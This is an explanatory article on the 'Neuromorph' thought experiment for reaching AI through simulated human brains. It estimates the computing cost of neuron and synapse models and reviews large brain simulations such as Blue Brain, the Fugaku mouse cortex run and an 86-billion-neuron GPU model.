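# Running simulated human brains as a route to artificial intelligence: method, computing cost and likely result

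## The proposal: scan a brain, fill in the gaps, run it for a year and search

"Neuromorph" is a proposed route to artificial intelligence that starts with a scan of a human brain. Engineers would build a computer model that resembles the scan, guess at whatever the scan had missed, and run the model for a simulated year to see whether it learned to do anything. If it produced only noise, they would change the guesses and try again, up to ten billion times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher then studying AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, described the proposal in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. Kokotajlo credited the idea to Connor Leahy, who had commented on a draft.

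The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require waiting for neuroscience to be complete. Scientists expect a faithful digital copy of a human brain to take a few more decades, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026). Neuromorph would instead guess where the biology is unknown and use a computer search to discard the bad guesses.

### Neurons, synapses and operations

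A neuron is a cell that collects small electrical currents through its branches. When the voltage in its cell body passes a threshold, it fires, sending a brief pulse down an output fibre. A synapse is a junction where that fibre meets another neuron. A pulse arriving there usually releases a chemical that pushes the receiving cell towards firing or away from it, and the size of the push is the connection strength, or weight. Experience changes these strengths, and over longer periods it adds and removes synapses. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and a brain learns largely through them.

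The number of neurons in the human brain is usually put at 86 billion, although Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) gives 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to the single synapse. It is not enough to determine how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds.

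To simulate all this, a computer divides time into short steps. At each step it recalculates the state of every neuron from the neuron's previous state and the signals that have just arrived. Each recalculation takes a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the total computation a brain model uses over a year, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the rate it needs to keep pace with a living brain.

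### Simulation and emulation

Most work on putting brains into computers has had a more demanding goal than Neuromorph's. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished simulation from emulation, two things people often confuse. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

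They also gave a formal version. Let x(t) be the complete state of a brain at time t. The state changes under a rule f that depends on the input I, and it produces an output O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

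Taken strictly, this definition may rule out brains. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows until the outputs no longer match, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The model may then behave differently from the original brain, but only in ways that brain could have behaved.

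*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

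Neuroscientists also use "brain simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of a brain's activity, whether or not it matches a particular brain. Neuromorph is a simulation in this sense. It would not qualify as an emulation under the minimum criteria in the web edition of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, because they include an accurate connectome at the level of synapses and Neuromorph's wiring is partly random.

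### A trillion times more computing

Kokotajlo offered Neuromorph as one answer to a thought experiment, not as a project for anyone to start building. In the thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer on Earth a trillion (10^12) times faster in 2016 and enlarges memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas they actually had, and the scenario runs until the end of 2020. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In the hypothetical, projects of that size would have 10^35 FLOP.

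What could people build with that much computation? And how likely is it that any of the results would be transformative, meaning that it would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did? The answer to the second question could be used to check a forecasting model published by Ajeya Cotra. Her model used a probability distribution over the computation needed to train a transformative system with current knowledge, and Kokotajlo read its median as roughly 10^35 FLOP. Anyone who found the imagined projects convincing at that budget had a reason to expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did.

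The other four projects were OmegaStar, a game-playing network the size of a human brain; Amp(GPT-7), an enormous language model whose copies work together like a bureaucracy; Crystal Nights, a rerun of evolution in a virtual world; and Skunkworks, automated engineering that tests its designs in simulation. Kokotajlo thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed.

The scenario's best-known number, 10^35, is its computing budget, which was fixed before Neuromorph entered the discussion. Kokotajlo chose ten billion trials to use up that budget, not from an estimate of how many a search would need. Readers can, however, check the figure for the computing needed to simulate one brain for one year, because it rests on a published operation count.

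### The procedure

The first step is to scan someone's brain. Kokotajlo presumed that the scanners of 2020 could not capture enough to reconstruct a particular person, but the method does not require this. The builders use the scan as a template and make a simulated brain that resembles it as closely as possible.

The builders then fill in the rest with random but biologically plausible details. If the scan shows that a synapse exists but not how strong it is, they could draw a strength at random from the range measured in living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom observed in 2008 that large simulations were already doing something similar, with modellers drawing the differences between individual neurons from a preset distribution rather than from scans.

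The finished model also needs a body and surroundings to sense and act on, so it gets a simulation of the relevant parts of a body and a virtual environment with realistic physics. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete body simulation would take around 10^14 FLOP/s, and an environment convincing to all the senses several times that. Together these come to less than one per cent of Kokotajlo's figure for the brain. An environment that only gives the brain enough input to act and react would take even less computation, and Sandberg and Bostrom think existing video game engines might already be good enough for testing.

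Then the model runs for a simulated year. Kokotajlo expected gibberish at first but hoped the model would become coherent, because children also begin with randomly connected neurons and still learn. A footnote in the post adds that an infant's wiring is not completely random. But children have far too many neurons for their genes to specify each connection, so Kokotajlo inferred that the space of possible starting arrangements "can't be that big", while admitting to being out of his depth. The inference is weaker than it looks, because even a short recipe can be very hard to find. Ten billion blind trials are enough to exhaust the combinations of only about 33 yes-or-no choices. The search would have to build on partial successes, which would require half-working brains to exist and be recognisable.

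After the simulated year, the search may alter the simulation's settings, the rules by which the neurons change from moment to moment, the conditions from which each run starts, and the uncertain parts of the wiring. Kokotajlo named stochastic gradient descent as the method. This is the standard way of training neural networks, in which a computer works out how a small change in each number would affect the error and adjusts them all accordingly. The rest of the description sounds more like breeding, with generations that each have a population of brains, and Kokotajlo wrote of "selection" in the comments under the post. Breeding needs only a score for each brain at the end of its year, whereas gradient descent needs a way to trace the final error back through a year of simulated activity. The post does not specify what the score would be, one of several details that critics picked up.

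The cycle repeats for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each.

### The arithmetic

The cost estimate takes four multiplications.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron for one second | 1,200 FLOP per millisecond × 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP |
| One brain for one second | × 10^11 neurons | 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP |
| One brain-year | × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds | about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, rounded up to 10^25 |
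| The whole search | × 10^5 generations × 10^5 brains | 10^10 brain-years, about 10^35 FLOP |

A brain-year is one simulated brain run for one year of its own time, however long the computation takes. Several of the inputs have little effect on the total. Across Goriely's range for the number of neurons, a brain-year takes between 2.3 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and rounding up to 10^25 covers the whole range. Without the rounding, the whole search takes 3.8 × 10^34 FLOP.

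The 1,200 figure matters most to the estimate. Kokotajlo took it from Sandberg and Bostrom, who took it from a review of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. It is for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels, the gates in the cell's membrane that open and close to produce each electrical pulse. This model needs a lot of computation compared with others of its kind. The simplest one in the same list, which only adds up inputs and fires at a threshold, needs 5 FLOP per millisecond. Kokotajlo had described Hodgkin-Huxley as the most detailed model available in 2008, and later added a correction from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a more recent report, that more detailed ones now existed.

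But the 1,200 operations cover only the cell body, not the neuron's branches or synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that dividing each neuron into many separately simulated pieces would require 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation. Leaving out synapses is a problem for Neuromorph because the simulated year is meant to let the brain learn, and learning happens mostly at synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly a hundred times Kokotajlo's rate. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a budget of 10^35 FLOP would cover some 300 million brain-years rather than ten billion. That is still a great many, and nobody knows how many the search would need, so the higher estimate does not by itself rule out the proposal.

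The total amount of computation also doesn't reflect the order in which the work must happen. The 100,000 brains of one generation can run side by side, but each generation has to wait for the results of the one before. In real time, the search would take 100,000 years. To fit it into the five years of the thought experiment, each generation would have to finish its simulated year in about 26 minutes, some 20,000 times faster than a living brain. The thought experiment assumes that the Compute Fairy provides this speed, but real machines would have to achieve it as well as supply the total computation.

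### A brain that is nobody's

Kokotajlo wrote in the post's comments that Neuromorph is not an attempt to emulate one particular brain, which is what people who hope to "upload" themselves want. Even if the project worked, he would be "extremely surprised" if the result were recognisably the person whose brain was scanned, and mildly surprised if it seemed human-like at all.

He imagined more gradual progress. After a few generations of selection, the simulated brains would work about as well as ordinary artificial neural networks of the same size. They would get decent results on games and text prediction, but with plenty of glitches. Further selection would rediscover many of the tricks that evolution built into the brain and bypass others. The final system would probably be no smarter than a human, but it would be cheaper, faster and capable enough to be transformative.

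Not having to reproduce a particular person removes a large part of the difficulty. The 2026 memo divides whole-brain emulation into two tasks: scanning the specific connections of the brain to be copied, and finding the general rules by which neurons compute and change. A copy needs both. A lifetime's experience is presumably stored in the pattern of synapses, so whenever the builders guess a connection wrongly, the copy may lack something the original knew. In Neuromorph, a wrong guess does harm only if it stops the brain from learning. Neuromorph still needs the general rules, but it relies on the search to find rules that work, whether or not biology uses them.

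Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success places an "individual brain emulation", which retains most of one person's memories and skills, near the top. One step below is a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn but doesn't reproduce any particular person. Neuromorph could fall short of that step too and still count as a success, because Kokotajlo asked only for something intelligent. But the more the search changes the neurons' rules and wiring, the less the scan contributes. At the extreme, the project becomes a search for any brain-sized network that learns, starting from a human brain.

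Assessing the proposal therefore means using the evidence on simulated brains to answer three questions. How much computing does it take to simulate a brain for a year if the model includes synapses that learn? Could a search of any feasible size find the missing details, starting from brains that at first produce gibberish? If one of those brains began to learn, what kind of intelligence could it have after a year of experience, without any of the scanned person's memories?

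## Counting the operations: how much compute a simulated brain needs

Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s covers updating a brain's neurons but not its synapses, of which there are roughly 2,000 for every neuron. Including them could raise the compute required by about 14 per cent or by more than a hundredfold, depending mainly on how often the software recalculates inactive synapses.

### The method

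The count is plain multiplication. Suppose a brain has N neurons and S synapses, and the computer moves the simulation forward in steps of Δt seconds. Then

FLOP/s = (N × a + S × b) / Δt

where a is the number of operations in one update of a neuron and b is the number in one update of a synapse. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the synapses cost more than the neurons unless a neuron update takes at least 2,000 times as many operations as a synapse update.

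Halving the time step doubles the computation. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out a suitable length for the step from biology. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fires first, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds. They thought a simulation would probably need a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of pulses fully. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, which is a reason to use steps of that length, or 10,000 updates a second. A model that followed individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter.

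Published operation counts for neuron models usually combine a and Δt into a single figure, the number of operations per simulated millisecond. Kokotajlo's 1,200 is one such figure, and it amounts to 120 operations per update with steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

### What each neuron model costs

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest that produces pulses. It treats the cell's membrane as a capacitor with a leak. Incoming current I raises the voltage V, and the leak draws it back towards a resting value V₀:

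τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

Here τ sets how slowly the charge drains away, and R is the membrane's resistance. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a pulse and resets the voltage. Running the model takes about 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond, according to the counts that Zanichelli and colleagues collected. The model has no ion channels or branches. In its basic form, it also leaves out the bursts of firing and shifting thresholds found in real neurons.

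Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, for the cell's recovery after a pulse, and has four adjustable parameters. Different settings produce regular firing, bursts and other patterns. The model takes 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond when run coarsely, but hundreds or thousands for accurate timing. Its behaviour can also shift when the time step changes.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the currents that produce the pulse:

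C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacitance. The last three terms are the currents through the sodium channels, the potassium channels and a general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of its path, and each E is the voltage at which that path's current stops. The variables m, h and n measure how far the channels' gates have opened, and each follows its own voltage-dependent equation. The computer therefore has to solve four linked equations, several containing exponentials, which takes a few hundred to well over 1,000 FLOP per millisecond.

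A neuron model that needs more computation does not always reproduce a wider range of behaviour. In Izhikevich's comparison, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the simplest integrate-and-fire model has 3 of the features on a list of biological firing patterns. Hodgkin-Huxley has 19 and takes 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while Izhikevich's model has 21 and takes 13 FLOP. The advantage of Hodgkin-Huxley is that each of its parameters stands for something an experimenter could measure in a cell.

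That link matters less for Neuromorph than for most brain models, because its neurons must be able to learn but don't have to be biologically correct. Replacing 1,200 with 13 would cut Kokotajlo's rate to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But the 13 comes from the inventor of the model that did best in the comparison, and the extra compute needed for accurate runs would cancel much or all of the reduction.

All three models, in their basic form, treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage. Real neurons have branches, which can produce electrical events of their own and can respond differently when two signals arrive together. To represent this, modellers divide the cell into compartments, pieces that each have their own voltage and exchange current with their neighbours. Simulating each compartment takes about as much computation as simulating a whole single-point neuron. Detailed models have hundreds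 or thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations. Using that few would multiply the computation for neurons by at most five.

Molecular dynamics, at the far end of the scale, follows individual atoms. Typical runs cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of simulated time, or a few microseconds on high-performance computers. Many important processes in ion channels take milliseconds or longer, so nobody expects to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

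### Updating every synapse at every step

Synapse models also range from simple to elaborate. In the simplest, each synapse has a fixed weight, and an arriving pulse makes the receiving cell's current jump by that amount. A more realistic version makes the current rise and fade, often along a curve called an alpha function, proportional to t × e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the pulse arrived. The more elaborate Tsodyks-Markram model gives each synapse a pool of resources that pulses use up and that refills over time, so it can reproduce how a real synapse weakens or strengthens for a few seconds under repeated use.

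Zanichelli and colleagues built two reference scenarios from these parts. The "simplified lower-bound" scenario combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses. The "illustrative moderately complex" scenario uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. Neither includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. Both also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, and glial cells, which are non-neuronal. Because of these omissions, the more complex scenario is not an upper limit on the compute needed.

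The compute it needs for a human brain is easy to reconstruct. A compartment takes about 700 FLOP per millisecond, within the range for Hodgkin-Huxley, so a neuron with five compartments takes 3.5 million FLOP/s, and 86 billion neurons take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A Tsodyks-Markram synapse has three changing quantities, and updating all three takes about eight operations. At 10,000 updates a second, each synapse takes 80,000 FLOP/s, and 170 trillion synapses take 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, of which 98 per cent is for synapses.

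The total therefore depends almost entirely on the eight operations, the number of synapses and the 10,000 updates. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the compute needs of synapse models much less than those of neuron models, although synapses often account for most of the computation. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Wang and Aimone (2024) use 10^15 in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, which would raise the total about sixfold. They also conclude that synapses are the limiting factor, chiefly because signals have to pass between processors. They suspect that adding learning and realistic branches could eventually make neurons the larger computing load again, but describe this as speculation.

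Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple simulated neuron needs one to ten million operations per second. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 8.6 × 10^16 to 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A leaky integrate-and-fire cell accounts for at most 40,000 of each neuron's operations per second, so nearly all the rest are presumably for its synapses.

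### Updating a synapse only when a pulse arrives

Most of the 1.4 × 10^19 operations are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire about one to five times a second on average, so if a computer updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, at least 99.9 per cent of the updates will involve no new pulse. Event-driven simulation skips those updates. Between pulses, the quantities in a Tsodyks-Markram synapse decay along known exponential curves, so when a pulse arrives, the computer can work out with a single calculation how far they have decayed since the last one.

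That calculation takes about 100 operations, most of them for the three exponentials. At one pulse a second, each synapse therefore needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all 170 trillion need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The neurons still need regular updates because their voltages and gates change continuously. Including them brings the total for the whole brain to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Sorting pulses and sending them between processors could raise this towards 10^18 FLOP/s.

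For the scenario with five-compartment neurons, the arithmetic supports a smaller saving from event-driven synapses than the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. If each Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs 300 to 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, the neurons alone need 1.3 × 10^17 to 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, however the synapses are simulated. Event-driven synapses could then save at most a factor of about 30 to 100. The lower-bound scenario leaves room for a larger saving because its neurons need much less compute.

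Sandberg and Bostrom seem to contradict even this, since they concluded in 2008 that event-driven and ordinary simulations of a brain would be about equally fast. The disagreement is mostly over what the words mean. Their formula for an ordinary simulation was

cost per second = N × a / Δt + N × F × p × c

where F is the number of pulses a neuron fires per second, p is the number of synapses per neuron and c is the cost of delivering one pulse to one synapse. In this formula the neurons are on a clock, but a synapse costs something only when a pulse reaches it. That is essentially the arrangement that Zanichelli and colleagues call event-driven. Sandberg and Bostrom used the term for a simulation that has no clock at all and updates a neuron whenever it receives a pulse. A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives 10,000 pulses a second, so its updates would come just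 as often as with a clock set to 0.1 milliseconds.

In a dense network that fires rapidly, managing the queue of pulses can take as much computation as event-driven updating saves. Some models of learning track calcium inside each synapse, and if the calcium level interacts with the cell's voltage between pulses, the computer can't use a simple formula to calculate the synapse's state at the next pulse.

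### How much the missing synapses matter

Kokotajlo's rate of 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s covers neurons but not synapses. If the computer also updates every synapse at every step, it needs another 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the estimate is too low by a factor of about 115. A total of 10^35 FLOP would then be enough for about 2,300 generations instead of 100,000.

If synapses are event-driven and fire once a second, they add 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 14 per cent, which is too little to change Kokotajlo's rounded figure. Under the less favourable assumptions of 10^15 synapses and five pulses a second, the synapses would need 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about four times as much as the neurons. The total, roughly 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, is still far less than updating everything all the time would require.

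The figure of 10^17 omits synapses, where most of the brain's learning happens, yet it may be roughly right for a well-written simulator with simple neurons. Kokotajlo based it on Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which take so much compute that the total happens to be enough for simpler neurons and their synapses.

### More detail: the 2008 levels

All of this assumes that a model of pulses and currents is detailed enough. Sandberg and Bostrom instead listed eleven possible levels of detail and estimated the processing needed for eight of them. The lowest estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model that represents groups of neurons by their average activity. People usually quote the range only up to 10^30 FLOP/s, for a model that tracks the locations and states of protein complexes, but the highest estimate is 10^43 FLOP/s, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

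Participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought three levels the most plausible, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a review of such estimates:

- a network of pulsing neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s
- electrophysiology, meaning a model divided into compartments with their own electrical state, at 10^22
- the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each compartment, at 10^25.

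Two of these figures do not follow from their inputs. For the network of pulsing neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection at each step, and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19 operations a second. For electrophysiology, they assume 10^15 compartments, each using 1,000 operations per millisecond, which gives 10^21 operations a second. Reaching 10^22 would require 1,000 operations per compartment every tenth of a millisecond. The errors hardly affected the roadmap, which aimed to predict when computers would be fast enough, because a factor of ten moved its dates by only about five years. But an error of that size would change the number of brains a search could run on a fixed budget tenfold.

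The corrected 10^19 is close to the 1.4 × 10^19 of the 2025 scenario, but the agreement is partly luck. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed six times as many synapses but updated them a tenth as often, and these differences largely offset each other.

The metabolome figure may be too high for a different reason. It assumes 10,000 updates a second for every molecule in the model, although much of a cell's chemistry is slow. Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene expression, the process by which cells make proteins from their genes, takes minutes to hours and so wouldn't need the short time steps of a neuron's voltage. If a simulator updated all the chemistry once a second, the figure would fall from 10^25 to 10^21. Some of the relevant chemistry, such as the flow of calcium, is too fast for that, so a model that mixed fast and slow updates would presumably fall between the two figures.

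Nobody knows which level of detail Neuromorph would need. About 200 kinds of molecule help change the strength of synapses, but most of them may duplicate a few basic functions. If so, a handful of numbers per synapse might be enough for learning. Otherwise, a model that uses less compute could run well but never learn anything useful.

### Less detail: Carlsmith's estimate

Some estimates are much lower than any of these because they were made to answer a different question. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, whether or not that software resembled a brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

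The first, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Simple arithmetic shows roughly where such numbers come from. If 170 trillion synapses each pass on one pulse a second, and each pulse takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is between 1.7 × 10^14 and 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second. This is the event-driven count again, with less computation per synapse and without the Hodgkin-Huxley cells.

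The functional method estimates the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain that computers can already approximate, usually the retina or the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it is unclear what the visual cortex does in full, how well existing programs match it, and whether the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He takes the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. Some estimates based on recent models of retinal neurons are higher, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

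Carlsmith derives an upper bound from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. That assumption is open to argument, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound.

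The communication method estimates the brain's computing needs from the rate at which signals travel around it. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly. AI Impacts tried a version of it, estimating how many connections the brain's signals cross each second and comparing this with the performance of eight supercomputers, which gave 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The result depends on brains and supercomputers having the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, which AI Impacts assumed but had not investigated.

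Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, with a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He is a philosopher by training and presents these as personal judgements. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured low numbers.

The figure of 10^15 does not directly apply to Neuromorph, which starts by simulating the brain's neurons and synapses. A pocket calculator does long division as well as a person using very few operations, but a simulation of how the person does it would still have to include every neuron and synapse involved. Later generations might need less compute if the search found ways to drop unnecessary biology, and Kokotajlo did expect selection to bypass some of the brain's tricks, but the early generations would need enough for the full simulation.

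Carlsmith's figure also covers only running a finished system. Creating one usually takes far more compute. His example is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The ten billion brain-years in Neuromorph's search correspond to that training.

### From operations per second to the cost of a search

Multiplying each rate by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the compute needed for one brain-year. The last column shows the compute needed for the ten billion brain-years in Kokotajlo's scenario.

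| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP per brain-year | FLOP per 10^10 brain-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, matching task performance | 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^32 |
| Schons, simple neurons | 8.6 × 10^16 to 8.6 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^34 to 2.7 × 10^35 |
| Kokotajlo, neurons without synapses | 1.2 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^34 |
| Five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 9.5 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^34 to 3.2 × 10^35 |
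| Sandberg and Bostrom, pulsing neurons (as printed) | 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^35 |
| Five-compartment neurons, all synapses updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^36 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology (as printed) | 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 3.2 × 10^39 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^32 | 3.2 × 10^42 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, protein complexes | 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^37 | 3.2 × 10^47 |

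Kokotajlo's total of 10^35 FLOP is a fair estimate if simple or event-driven models are good enough, since the rows for those models are all within about a factor of four of it. Simulating more detail quickly makes the search impossible. If each brain needs 10^22 FLOP/s, 10^35 FLOP would cover about 320,000 brain-years, or three generations of 100,000 brains. At 10^25 FLOP/s it would cover 320 brain-years, and at 10^30 it would run one brain for 28 hours.

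Every row counts only useful arithmetic, but real machines also spend time waiting for data. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation that gives an idea of the difference, with a design close to the more complex 2025 scenario. Researchers used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to run 22 million six-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with 11 billion synapses, each of which had three changing quantities. The machine had a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, which was in principle enough time for 6.8 × 10^16 operations. The counting method, with the same number of operations per compartment and per synapse as before, gives about 10^15, roughly 70 times fewer. Shorter time steps than the assumed 0.1 milliseconds could account for part of the gap. If a human-scale simulation were equally inefficient, 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic would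 require a machine with a nominal speed of about 10^21 FLOP/s.

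## What the largest brain simulations have shown about speed and hardware

Supercomputers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. The neurons were of the simplest kind, the synapses could not learn, and the fastest published run took 65 seconds to simulate one second. Even so, these runs are better evidence than operation counts of how long it would take to simulate a year, because they include the time a machine spends moving data.

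### Detailed models of rodent tissue

The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a single column of rat cortex, down to the ion channels, on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. The project drew mainly on data from 15,000 experiments (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, *Digital Twin Brain*, 2023). In 2015 project leader Henry Markram and a large team published a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons with some 37 million synapses. Each neuron took around 20,000 equations, so the computer had to solve more than 600 million at every time step. The model reproduced many laboratory recordings of cortical activity, but it was an isolated piece of tissue with no senses or body, and it performed no task. A later Blue Brain model added plasticity and had 219,000 neurons and 872 million synapses. A human brain has about 400,000 times as many neurons as that model.

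Researchers have since extended this kind of detail to the whole cortex of a mouse. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced that they had run a model with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions on the supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds, according to GeekWire (2025). Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

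The announcement shows the cortex at rest. The model lacks plasticity and neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. This concerns memory more than speed. The macaque brain has over 600 times as many neurons as the mouse model, which already used most of the machine. If the work grew in proportion, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours. A human brain has 14 times as many neurons as a macaque brain.

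### Models with 86 billion neurons

To reach human scale, researchers have had to give up nearly all of this detail. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues ran 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. They based the model on one author's MRI scans, which gave the volume of grey matter in each small block of the brain and a rough probability that any two blocks were connected. The individual connections were random.

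Lu and colleagues report that their model has 47.8 trillion synapses, but it may have only half as many connections. They gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum, which contains most of the neurons. Those averages give a total of 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published figure. They probably counted each connection twice, once for each of the two receptor types it acts on. By either count, the model has far fewer synapses than the 170 trillion in a real brain.

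The simulation's speed depended on how often its neurons fired. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons averaged 7 pulses per second, 78.8 seconds at 15, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time comes from the slowest of these cases. The 65-second figure is more relevant because real cortical neurons average fewer than 7 pulses per second.

Lu and colleagues tested the model against functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. With the subject at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The fitting method kept adjusting the synapses to follow the scan, so this correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also did the fitting on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then drew the full model's settings from the fitted distributions.

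The second test was closer to a task. The subject rated how pleasant 30 pictures were, and the researchers tried to predict the ratings from the model's activity. The model's input came from the subject's brain scans rather than from the pictures. The researchers used the scans to estimate activity in the primary visual area, then injected a matching current into the same part of the model. A separate statistical model, trained on the subject's real brain activity, converted the simulated activity into predicted ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones. This is some evidence that activity spreads through the model roughly as it does through the brain, but not that the model can judge a picture.

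The model also leaves out learning and the time signals take to travel between neurons. It runs in steps of one millisecond, and after one second its voltages differed by around 5 per cent from those of a run with steps a thousand times shorter. The error grows in longer runs. Lu and colleagues considered this error acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but it is probably too large for a simulated year in which synapses learn from the precise timing of pulses.

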